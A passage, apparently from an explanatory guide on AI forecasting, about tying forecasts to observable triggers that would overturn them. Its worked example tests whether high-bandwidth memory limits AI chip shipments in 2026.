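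7. State what observation would overturn the result, and by when.

The last step, and the easiest to skip, is to check the forecast against what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that decision-makers tie their reassessments to concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. It also recommends that independent researchers compare models' predictions with actual outcomes.

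An analyst could test the claim that memory is the binding input in 2026 by using the number of AI chips shipped this year as the output. Over one year, the scarcest input largely determines output. Cutting the supply of high-bandwidth memory by 10% would cut shipments by nearly 10%. Adding 10% would probably help less, because packaging and logic were also short this year. Raising all three together would add the most chips. So memory is a binding input in 2026, but the evidence does not support calling it the only one. In a sweep for 2030, power could easily take its place.

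The outside evidence for a real memory shortage is strong. Customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and signed multi-year agreements, which they would be unlikely to do if they meant to cancel their orders. But this evidence is about the world's supply of chips, and a rich lab may still be able to get enough memory by paying more.

The claim that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is limiting chip supply would be wrong if HBM output rose by a third and chip shipments hardly changed, or if HBM prices fell while buyers waited just as long for chips.
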